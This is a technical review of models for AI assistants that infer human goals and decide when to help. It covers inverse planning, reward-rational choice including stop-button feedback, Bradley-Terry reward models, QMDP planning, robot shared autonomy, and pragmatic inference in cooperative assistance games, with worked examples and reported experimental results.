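People also stop resembling inverse planners when there are too many plans to consider. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 adults an agent gathering parts on a grid to build an item. There were several copies of each part, so the agent could build the same item in many ways. Participants rated how likely the agent was to be building each of four items. The predictions of full inverse planning correlated at 0.77 with their average ratings, compared with 0.92 for a model that favours easily predicted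 plans. Full inverse planning also fitted worse when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect. Nakahashi and Yamada chose their nine tasks so that the two models would disagree, so 0.77 probably understates how well inverse planning does in general. A few participants' ratings matched inverse planning better than the alternative.

In one example from Nakahashi and Yamada, a robot collects parts for a key. Its path would be a sensible way to open the orange door, except that a slightly shorter one exists, so full inverse planning yields the green door as the robot's goal. The researchers expect that people watching will often say orange, because they haven't worked out the shorter path. A person collecting the parts can overlook it too, and an assistant that plans better than they do would then take the oversight as evidence that they want something else.

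### Comparisons, corrections and stop commands

People reveal what they want in other ways than by walking towards it. They push a robot's arm aside, say which of two results they prefer or press the off button. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula can cover all of these. The modeller specifies a set C of options that the person was choosing from, and a "grounding" ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is then:

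P(c) = exp(β × expected reward of ψ(c)) / Σ exp(β × expected reward of ψ(c′))

The sum runs over all options c′ in C. Jeon and colleagues call such behaviour a reward-rational choice. A reward function scores only what the robot does, so a push or a sentence must be translated into robot behaviour before it can be scored.

| What the person does | Options | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
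| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | That trajectory |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Presses stop | Stop, or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or carry on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the robot knows | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
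| Rewards or punishes | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

They also derive the softmax rule another way. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. Softmax is the highest-entropy distribution that fits this description, so it assumes nothing else about which mistakes the person makes. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

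In a comparison, the options are on the screen. In most other cases the modeller has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For a stop button, for example, Jeon and colleagues give the person two options, to stop the robot now or let it finish. Ghosal and colleagues assume instead that the person can see the robot's whole plan and picks the best moment to stop it.

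Suppose a robot plans to take four steps, the last two across a rug, and the person presses stop after the second step. Standing still earns zero reward, and β = 1. The table gives the probability of this stop under three hypotheses about what the person wants.

| Reward for each step | Stop now or let it finish | Choice of stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, then −1, −1 on the rug | 0.88 | 0.50 |
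| +1 for every step | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| −1 for every step | 0.88 | 0.09 |

With two options, the assistant learns that the person didn't want it to continue, but cannot tell whether they were protecting the rug or wanted it to stay still from the start. With a choice of stopping times, protecting the rug is the better explanation by 5.8 to 1, since a person who disliked every step would probably have pressed the button sooner. An assistant using two options could recover some of this information by counting each earlier moment when the person let it continue as evidence.

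Modellers disagree about corrections in the same way. Dragan's slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, compare the robot's action after a push only with what it would have done without one. From this, the robot can infer that the push was an improvement. If the options include every possible push, as in Jeon and colleagues' table, the robot can also infer that the person didn't want to move the arm further or in another direction.

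For instructions, the option set is everything the person could have said, which gives the robot a reason not to take their words too literally. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still could have said so, which makes that reading less likely.

The formula fits some cases less closely. For example, a robot can learn from the state of a room when it arrives. If nobody has stepped on a carpet, people probably want to keep it clean. The original method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have left the room in that state. To fit their formula, Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those histories inside the exponential, which gives a different likelihood.

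Once every kind of behaviour has a softmax likelihood, the assistant can combine the evidence by multiplying the likelihoods, provided the person's errors are independent given the goal. It can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative about the goal. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were better for refining the result. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on β, and that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very noisy.

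### The Bradley–Terry model

When there are only two options, the reward-rational formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Developers now use it to train language models from human preferences. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

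In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rater judges finished answers, so the reward model can score them directly, without the planning in step 1 of inverse planning. But the method still assumes that raters make mistakes in the way the softmax rule predicts.

Developers usually leave β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier research did this, including the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. The omission does little harm with one group of raters and one kind of feedback, because the reward model can scale its scores to fit the data. If raters prefer answer A 73% of the time, the model learns a gap of 1 between the answers, and if they prefer it 95% of the time, it learns a gap of about 3. This gap is the true difference in value multiplied by the raters' β. Developers therefore can't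 tell from the comparisons whether a 73% preference came from careful raters who saw a small difference or careless raters who saw a large one.

Fixing β at 1 matters more when something else sets the scale of the rewards, or when the assistant combines kinds of feedback that differ in reliability. If people make more mistakes when demonstrating a task than when comparing two results, a shared β gives the demonstrations too much weight. Ghosal and colleagues therefore estimate a separate β for each kind of feedback.

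## How does the assistant decide when to help and when to keep watching?

Inverse planning gives the assistant a belief about the person's goal but doesn't determine when to act on it. Acting on a weak belief risks helping with the wrong thing, while waiting for a stronger one delays useful help. The right balance depends on how much the assistant can expect to learn from the person's next move, and therefore on β.

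### A planning problem with a hidden state

Once a designer fixes the human's policy, for instance as a softmax rule with a known β, only the assistant's policy is left to choose. The person becomes part of the environment, and the assistant knows the probabilities of their actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach because equilibria of the full game are intractable to compute.

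Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state, here the goal, is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues call the best assistant policy for a fixed human policy a best response.

Since the assistant can't see the goal, it plans with its belief b instead. Leaving out the visible state to keep the formula short, the value of a belief is:

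V(b) = max over actions a of [expected reward of a + γ × expected V(b′)]

Here b′ is the belief after the person's next move. The assistant doesn't know that move yet, but the softmax rule gives its probability under each goal, and Bayes' rule gives the belief that would follow. The formula therefore includes the value of learning without a separate bonus for curiosity. Information counts only if it could lead to better help later.

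### What one more move is worth

In the two-goal example, suppose the assistant can help towards A or B, and helping ends the episode. It gains 1 if it picks the right goal and loses 1 if it picks the wrong one. It also loses 0.1 for each move it watches before helping.

From an even belief, helping at once is worth 0, because the assistant is as likely to lose 1 as to gain 1. If it watches one move and then helps towards the goal that the move favours, it is right with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β)), so this plan is worth:

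(2p − 1) − 0.1

The net value of waiting to see the person's move is 0.36 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is −0.05, because the move is right only 52.5% of the time and the hint it gives is worth less than what the assistant loses by waiting. The break-even point is at about β = 0.2.

The assistant may also watch more than one move. After one move at β = 1, a second look is worth the 0.1 because the assistant can keep watching if the second move contradicts the first. If it had to act straight after the second move, the look would seem pointless, since a move in the same direction would only confirm its choice and a contrary move would leave it considering both goals equally likely. The best plan at β = 1 is to watch until one goal leads by two moves, which takes 3.3 moves on average and has an expected value of 0.43.

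| β | Value of watching one move, then helping | Best plan from an even belief | Value of best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | Don't watch | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | Watch one move | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.36 | Watch until one goal leads by two | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.66 | Watch until one goal leads by two | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.89 | Watch one move | 0.89 |

The assistant watches longest at intermediate values of β, which measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. It needs only one move from a very reliable person to learn what they want, and it stops watching a very erratic person early because learning enough from their moves would take too long.

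### The QMDP shortcut

This example is small enough to solve by hand, but most assistance problems are too large to solve exactly even by computer. An exact plan must specify an action for every possible history. In the door-opening game of Fern and colleagues, the user has nine actions and the assistant has five, so ten exchanges have up to 45^10, or about 3 × 10^16, possible histories. General POMDP solvers have improved, but Fern and colleagues judged them still too slow for an assistant that must replan each time it revises its model of the user.

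The usual shortcut is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995. Some researchers call it hindsight optimisation. For each goal, the assistant computes the Q-value of each of its own actions as if it knew that this was the goal. It then averages these values according to its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q_θ(a)

QMDP replaces one very hard problem with an ordinary planning problem for each goal. It assumes, in effect, that the assistant will learn the goal immediately after its next action. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that a real assistant must choose one policy for all the possible goals, whereas QMDP picks the best policy for each goal and then averages the results. Its estimates are therefore often too optimistic and never too pessimistic.

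In the two-goal example, QMDP gives watching a value of 0.9 for every β, because it assumes the assistant will know the goal one move later and then earn 1. Helping towards A is worth 2b − 1, where b is the belief in A, so the assistant won't help until it is 95% sure of the goal. The table shows the result when the assistant starts out believing both goals are equally likely.

| β | Lead that QMDP waits for | Average moves watched | Value |
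|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | About 540 | −53 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 22 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

The shortcut loses nothing here when β is 2 or higher, but it does very badly at β = 0.1, because at every step the assistant expects the next move to reveal what the human wants.

QMDP also leaves out the value of acting to gain information. Suppose the assistant could ask the person what they want and always get a true answer, with a penalty of 0.2 for asking. Asking is worth 0.8, nearly twice as much as the best watching plan at β = 1. But QMDP calculates values as if the assistant will learn the goal at the next step anyway, so it assigns 0.8 to asking and 0.9 to watching, and the assistant never asks.

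There are reasonable arguments for an assistant that does not actively seek information about a person's goal. Fern and colleagues argue that people pursuing a goal often reveal it quickly even if the assistant does nothing, so it has little need to seek information. Javdani and colleagues add that an assistant seeking information might steer a person into situations just to see what they would do, and that people find it frustrating to be treated as an oracle to be queried. Both arguments rely on the person's actions being informative, which in a softmax model means that β is not too low.

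### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues combined QMDP with a softmax model that adjusts to its user. The assistant starts by treating the softmax probabilities as a set number of past observations, then adds real observations to the count. For example, if softmax gives the right move in some state a probability of 73% and the designer gives this the weight of ten observations, the estimate rises to 87% after the user makes the right move ten times in that state. The assistant can be useful from the first session, and over time it learns habits that softmax can't represent, such as always taking the same one of two equally short routes.

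They tested this on 12 computer science students. In the door game, students helped by the more successful of two versions took on average 55% fewer actions than the minimum they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have reduced the number by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have reduced it by 78%. Opening a wrong door was no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant never had a reason to wait. The game is therefore a good test of the inference, but it doesn't test how well the assistant decides when to act.

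Timing mattered in a cooking game with eight recipes, where the user couldn't ignore what the assistant did. One version of the assistant waited until its belief strongly favoured one recipe, and it saved 54% of the user's actions. Another estimated the value of each step by simulating how the user would finish the dish alone. This version helped more readily and saved 64%.

Fern and colleagues also let the assistant search a few moves ahead, which accounts for some of the value of information that QMDP leaves out. With simulated users, a three-move search raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. The search made no significant difference in the cooking game. The door result probably overstates the benefit, because the simulated users chose their actions from the same policy that the assistant used to predict them.

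Their most practical test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file, in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions after each click. A simulated user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 under an existing program that made its suggestions only once. Some of this gain came from considering folders that the user had never opened. The simulated user never made a mistake, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles them.

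For a restricted class of problems, Fern and colleagues proved that a simple rule works well. In this class, each assistant action prepares for one user action, as opening a door prepares for walking through it. The user accepts any help that suits their goal, and unsuitable help does no harm. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything observed so far and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each rejected offer rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so with 64 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most six wrong offers.

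This proof assumes that the user only takes actions that are acceptable for their goal. Under softmax, no action rules out a goal, so a rejected offer never removes one from the list. The guarantee doesn't hold for people who make mistakes.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, an assistant must decide many times a second how much to add to their movements. Most earlier systems predicted a single goal and helped only once they were confident in it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) used QMDP to help with several goals at once. If a canteen, a block and a cup are all in front of the arm, moving forward helps reach all three. If the robot's hand is between two objects, no movement helps reach both, so the assistant adds little until the person's steering favours one of them.

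The assistant infers the goal using the soft Bellman version of the softmax rule, with a penalty for every moment that the hand hasn't reached its target. The model has no separate β because the size of the penalty serves the same purpose. When planning, the assistant assumes that the person will let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish. This assumption is plainly false, but it means that a poor model of human error can distort only the assistant's belief about the goal, not its predictions of what happens next.

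The assistant must also avoid treating its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. If it pushes the arm towards the cup and then infers the person's goal from the arm's path, it will become more confident that the person wants the cup and push harder. Javdani and colleagues therefore update the assistant's belief using only the joystick input.

Ten people with experience in robotics used both this system and an earlier one that predicted a goal and then blended its own motion with theirs. With the new system, they picked up objects significantly faster and with less joystick input. Even so, they leaned towards the old one, rating their preference 2.9 on average on a scale from 1 (old) to 7 (new), although with so few people this wasn't significantly different from neutral. One participant disliked the feeling that the new system had a mind of its own.

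People who liked the new system tended to let it do most of the steering and nudge it when it went wrong, while those who didn't often steered against it. The human model fits neither group well because it assumes that people steer as if the assistant weren't there.

The 2017 paper by Javdani and colleagues tested the approach on a harder task, guiding a fork to one of several bites of food on a plate. The system that predicted first was active only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start. The QMDP system turned the fork and moved towards all the bites straight away. This time users preferred the QMDP system, and they said that this early help was the most useful. In a third task, people wrapped boxes while a robot stamped other ones. The QMDP robot reduced idle time and collisions, but the results for total time were mixed, because a robot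 that waits for a confident prediction can then use a faster motion planner.

Helping early therefore makes the most sense when the goals are close together and the first part of the job is the same for all of them.

### Combining actions with instructions

People often say what they want as well as acting on it, but they rarely say all of it. Someone who asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys expects the listener to see which door they are walking towards. CLIPS, the system that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built, combines evidence from what people say and what they do.

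The assistant models the person as planning both their own actions and the assistant's. For each goal, it computes a softmax policy over pairs of actions, one for each of them, so the person's plan includes the help they expect. To model an instruction, it picks out a few important actions from the next steps of such a plan and uses a language model to estimate the probability that someone would express them in the instruction's words. It multiplies this probability by the softmax probability of the person's actions. It treats β as unknown and averages over 33 values between 0.125 and 32. Then it chooses its own action by QMDP.

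Like the robot arm, CLIPS must not treat its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. This mistake would be easy to make because the joint plan includes actions for the assistant. An assistant that had not yet moved could then conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a game with keys, doors and four coloured gems, and on 25 household tasks such as laying a table. The results table gives the average probability each version assigned to the true goal.

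| Evidence used | Keys and gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Better inference led to quicker help. In the gem game, plans were 1.26 times as long when the assistant used only instructions and 1.68 times as long when it used only actions. One hundred people judged the same gem problems. Their average ratings correlated at 0.93 with the probabilities CLIPS assigned to the possible goals and at 0.96 with its choices of how to help.

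CLIPS could also help sensibly while still unsure. In one problem, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, for the same reason that the robot moves its fork towards all the bites.

These experiments don't test the decision to keep watching. The assistant saw a fixed series of actions and at least one instruction, formed its belief, and then acted on that belief without updating it. The researchers wrote the actions and instructions, and the assistant then helped a simulated person who followed a joint plan much like the one CLIPS assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in many situations a confused assistant should ask a question, which QMDP gives it no reason to do, and they leave this to future work.

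### Other ways to handle an uncertain goal

Later systems keep the basic design but vary what the assistant expects to learn. In *NOPA* (2023), a home assistant updates its belief about the person's goal as the person acts, carries out the first step of a helping plan, then replans. Its reward is the probability that the goal has been achieved minus a penalty for each action, which discourages it from acting when it has little idea what the person wants.

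*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which builds on work by Shah and colleagues, studies an assistant that learns nothing about the goal until a set time and then learns it completely. Watching is useless before then, and the assistant needs to avoid closing off options. The best policy trades off expected reward against the ability to pursue many different goals later. QMDP also assumes that the assistant will learn the goal completely, but after a single step.

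An assistant could also do without goals. *AvE* (2020) rewards it for increasing the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much influence they have over what happens next. This requires no list of goals and no β. In the two-goal example, such an assistant would keep both A and B within reach but would have no reason to favour either, even when the person was clearly heading for one of them.

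Other researchers include the value of information in the assistant's planning. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the assistant chooses what advice to give by searching through simulated futures, taking into account how its beliefs would change. Laidlaw and colleagues use a related search in their Minecraft game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure learning in their repeated game by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. They give the first efficient algorithms with proven upper bounds on this gap, which hold when the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. They also prove that if the sequence can adapt to what the players do, there are fundamental limits to how well any assistant can learn.

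## What changes when the human anticipates the assistant's response?

In most of the models so far, the person acts as if they were alone. But someone who knows that an assistant is watching may choose an action partly for its effect on what the assistant does next. A cook who wants soup might start with the tomatoes because no other dish on the menu needs them. The Q-value of a human action then depends on the assistant's response, which depends on how the assistant interprets the action, and therefore on how it thinks people choose. A modeller can handle this circularity by looking for policies that are consistent with one another, or by stopping the reasoning after a few steps.

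### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, looked for consistent policies in games generally. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily, and judges each action by its expected payoff given what the other players really do, mistakes included. In the softmax version, player i's probability of choosing action a is:

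σ_i(a) = exp(β U_i(a, σ_others)) / Σ exp(β U_i(a′, σ_others))

Here U_i is player i's expected payoff and σ_others denotes the other players' choice probabilities. Each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's, so an equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that putting the probabilities into the right-hand side for every player gives the same probabilities back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that an equilibrium always exists.

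For example, suppose two friends each pick one of two cafés without talking to each other. Both get 2 if they meet at the first café, 1 if they meet at the second and 0 if they miss each other. If each goes to the first café with probability p, going there is worth 2p and going to the second is worth 1 − p. At β = 1, the equilibrium condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(−(3p − 1))), which gives p = 0.80.

A finite chain of reasoning gives a different answer from equilibrium, in which everyone's expectations are correct. At every level of the chain, the person expects a friend who reasons one step less than they do. Someone who expects their friend to choose at random goes to the first café 62% of the time. Someone who expects their friend to reason this way goes there 70% of the time, and the next level gives 75%, with further levels approaching 80%. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and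 cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, connects the two approaches by letting players differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. Players in one of its models have correct beliefs about these differences, while players in the other underestimate how responsive everyone else is.

At β = 5, the café game has three softmax equilibria, including one in which the friends nearly always meet at the first café and one in which they nearly always meet at the second. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the noise disappears, softmax equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In almost all games, following the softmax equilibrium as β rises from zero leads to a single Nash equilibrium, which in the café game is meeting at the first café.

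Assistance games unfold over time. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends quantal response equilibrium to such games by treating each player as a separate decision-maker at every point where they choose.

### Can noise explain any behaviour?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, object that the general theory can fit any choice probabilities above zero. They prove that in any finite game where players move once, some noise distribution makes those probabilities an equilibrium. This remains true if the noise must either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action.

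Suppose that one action is worth 1 more than another, yet a person takes the worse action 90% of the time. To explain this with their method, let the noise on the better action be uniform between −10 and 10. The noise on the worse action is the same number plus 2, except that a total above 10 wraps around to the bottom of the range. Both noise terms then have the same distribution, with an average of zero. But 90% of the time, the noise on the worse action is 2 higher than the noise on the better one, which outweighs the difference of 1 in value and makes the worse action look better.

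An experimenter in a laboratory knows the payoffs, whereas an assistant is trying to learn them. Haile and colleagues point out that when the noise is this unrestricted, choices in a single game contain no information about payoffs.

The softmax form avoids this by fixing the shape of the noise and leaving only β free. With three actions, it takes two numbers to describe a player's choices, and softmax usually confines those numbers to one or more curves. Haile and colleagues accept that this can be a strong restriction, but warn that it may exclude very little in a symmetric game with two actions. In the café game, some positive β can explain any value of p except those between one third and one half.

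In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replied to an earlier draft of the objection by restricting the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. Raising an action's expected payoff must make it more likely to be chosen, and actions with higher payoffs must be more likely than actions with lower ones. Softmax meets all these conditions, and the last one rules out the person who takes the worse action 90% of the time.

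The reply works, but a good fit in one game is weak evidence if researchers choose a new β for every game, as Haile and colleagues note they often do. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) makes a similar point about language models playing games of bluff and cooperation. It treats a fitted β as a summary of how a model responded to particular payoffs, not as a measure of the model's underlying rationality.

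### Adding the assistant's belief to the human's choice

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought this kind of reasoning into assistance games. Their human follows a softmax rule with an extra ingredient, the assistant's current belief b:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The Q-value is the reward the human and assistant can expect together, including any gain from better help once the assistant understands the goal. The human is *pedagogic* and chooses actions partly to reveal what they want. They do this only because an informed assistant is more useful, since the model has no separate reward for teaching. The assistant is *pragmatic* and accounts for this behavior by using the human's action probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A *literal* assistant interprets each action as if the human were working alone.

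The Q-value depends on the assistant's next belief, which depends on the human's policy, which depends on the Q-value. Fisac and colleagues therefore look for a fixed point at each step, working backwards from the end of the game. The solution is similar to a quantal response equilibrium, except that only the human makes errors. The assistant always takes the action with the highest expected value under its belief.

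In one example, a person wants soup but the assistant initially thinks they want salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal assistant still expects salad, whereas a pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. The table gives the probability of cooking the right dish when there are four recipes and the assistant starts with no idea which one the person wants.

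| Human | Literal assistant, human acting alone | Pragmatic assistant, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Teaching hardly helps at β = 1, where the person makes too many mistakes to send a clear signal. At β = 5 it more than doubles the success rate. These results are calculated for a modelled human, and the assistant knows exactly which model applies. Both the human and the assistant differ between the columns, so the table doesn't show which change matters more.

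Choosing a convention is also a problem. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, pressing the button of the matching color is an equilibrium, but so is pressing the other one. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the more obvious pairing, but the equations don't determine which one that is.

### A faster way to solve the game

In the original solution of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the planner searches over rules that specify a human action for every goal, such as "bread if I want a sandwich, tomatoes if I want soup". With three human actions and six recipes, it evaluates 3^6, or 729, rules at each step for each action the assistant might take.

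Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this search. The planner works backwards from the last step, so at any earlier step it already has the assistant's later plan and the value of that plan under each goal. From these it can calculate the human's Q-values, and so predict what the human will do. The value of an assistant's plan under a given goal is:

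value(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) × Q_H(s, a_H)

The sum runs over the human's actions. For a perfectly rational human, π_H puts all its weight on the best action, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal. For a softmax human, π_H is the softmax of the same Q-values. The method can also handle other kinds of error, such as usually taking the best action but occasionally picking one at random, as long as the human's choices depend only on the Q-values.

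With three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

Some behaviour in the solutions would make no sense for a person working alone. In one game, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but it lets the assistant infer that the person doesn't want soup, whereas preparing an ingredient that both dishes need could leave the assistant unsure which one the person wants.

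Malik and colleagues then paired different kinds of simulated humans with assistants trained to expect different kinds. The table gives the proportion of dishes that were right, with three ingredients and four recipes. The columns show which kind of human the assistant was trained to expect.

| Actual human | Teaches, no errors | Teaches, softmax errors | Acts alone, no errors | Acts alone, softmax errors |
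|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, softmax errors | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Acts alone, no errors | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Acts alone, softmax errors | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour matters much more here than the assistant's assumption. When the human teaches, a literal assistant that expects no errors does just as well as a pragmatic one. Small differences in the table are probably noise. When the human acts alone and makes no errors, the assistant that assumes exactly this should do at least as well as any other, but it scores 0.70 while another scores 0.74.

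Real people may not teach as the model predicts. In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues had 12 people prepare recipes with two virtual robots and told them which one, the pragmatic robot, was designed to expect teaching. The pragmatic robot's overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did clearly better with five recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. These reports are some evidence that people teach without being asked, although ten of the participants had a technical background and each task lasted only two steps.

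### The limit on literal inference

Lazarski and Fisac show that a literal assistant can fail even when the person makes no mistakes. In their example, a person and an assistant build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one more, then the assistant adds another. A block can go at the side or on top. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

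A person who wants the wide shape and ignores the assistant has one best move, which is to build at the side. A person who wants the tall shape has two equally good moves and makes each of them half the time. Building at the side therefore favours the wide shape by at most 2 to 1. If the assistant's prior belief in the wide shape is b, its belief after seeing this move can't exceed:

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

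Raising β brings the belief closer to this ceiling but never above it. At b = 0.2 the ceiling is 0.33, so the assistant still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the person builds on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that they want the tall shape and builds at the side. Either move leads to the tall shape, so the person cannot prevent it. The same happens for any prior below one third.

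The ceiling comes from counting tied actions, so it depends on how the programmer lists them, as in the duplicate problem. Lazarski and Fisac treat placements as one action if they differ only by a rotation or a shift of the whole structure.

### How pragmatic inference removes it

Their solution is a short chain of reasoning:

1. A literal human chooses by softmax, ignoring the assistant.
2. A literal assistant interprets the move on that basis and responds by softmax, with its own β.
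3. A pedagogic human chooses by softmax, anticipating this response.
4. A pragmatic assistant interprets the move as coming from the pedagogic human, and takes the best action for its belief.

Suppose b = 0.2 and the literal assistant responds with β = 1. Lazarski and Fisac calculate the pedagogic human's values on the assumption that this assistant expects perfect choices. If the person builds at the side, the assistant assigns probability 0.33 to the wide shape and builds on top 66% of the time. If the person builds on top, the assistant is certain of the tall shape and builds at the side 88% of the time. For someone who wants the tall shape, building on top is now worth 1.76 and building at the side 1.32, so the two moves are no longer tied. For someone who wants the wide shape, building at the side is still better, at 0.68 versus −0.24, so the best move now depends on which shape the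 person wants.

The next table gives the probability each assistant assigns to the wide shape after the person builds at the side. An assistant builds the wide shape only if this probability is above 0.5.

| Human's β | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The noise in the literal assistant's response is essential. If it always took its best action, it would complete the tall shape after either move, and the person would have no reason to prefer one move to the other. With very little noise, the reason is tiny. When the literal assistant's β is 10, the difference in value between the moves for a person who wants the tall shape falls from 0.44 to about 0.0025. The human's β would then have to exceed about 545 before the pragmatic assistant built the wide shape. The designer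 can choose the literal assistant's β freely because that assistant exists only in the chain of reasoning, but the argument still relies on a human who responds reliably to small differences in value.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this chain gives the best possible pair of policies in what they call action-separable games, in the limit where both values of β go to infinity. In these games, no action is a pedagogic human's best choice for more than one goal, and the pair can get as much reward when the human has to signal the goal as if the assistant had known it from the start. The block game qualifies because building on top is as good a first step towards the tall shape as building at the side. A game does not qualify if the person has to waste a turn to send a signal. Checking the two conditions takes little computation. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only on the block game, without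 human participants, and they leave to future work games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic assistant can go wrong if the person has no intention of communicating. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, to interpret a teacher literally or to read a lesson into the actions of someone who is just getting on with the task. They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

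1. Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant
2. Pedagogic human, literal assistant
3. Literal human, literal assistant
4. Literal human, pragmatic assistant

The proof compares each human-assistant pair with the next one in the ranking. The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. The second does at least as well as the third because, with a literal assistant, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human. This step requires the human to teach only well enough to improve on acting alone. The third pair does at least as well as the fourth because the literal assistant is the best response to the literal human.

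The block game illustrates the ranking. Suppose choices are perfectly reliable and the prior probability that the person wants the wide shape is b = 0.2. A pragmatic assistant and a human who teaches build the right shape in every game. A pragmatic assistant and a literal human succeed in only 60% of games, because they fail whenever the person wants the tall shape but happens to build at the side. A literal assistant succeeds in 80% of games with either kind of person, failing whenever the person wants the wide shape. If the assistant can't tell which kind of person it is working with, the pragmatic approach is therefore better only if more than half of people teach. When b is above one third, both assistants respond to each move in the same way.

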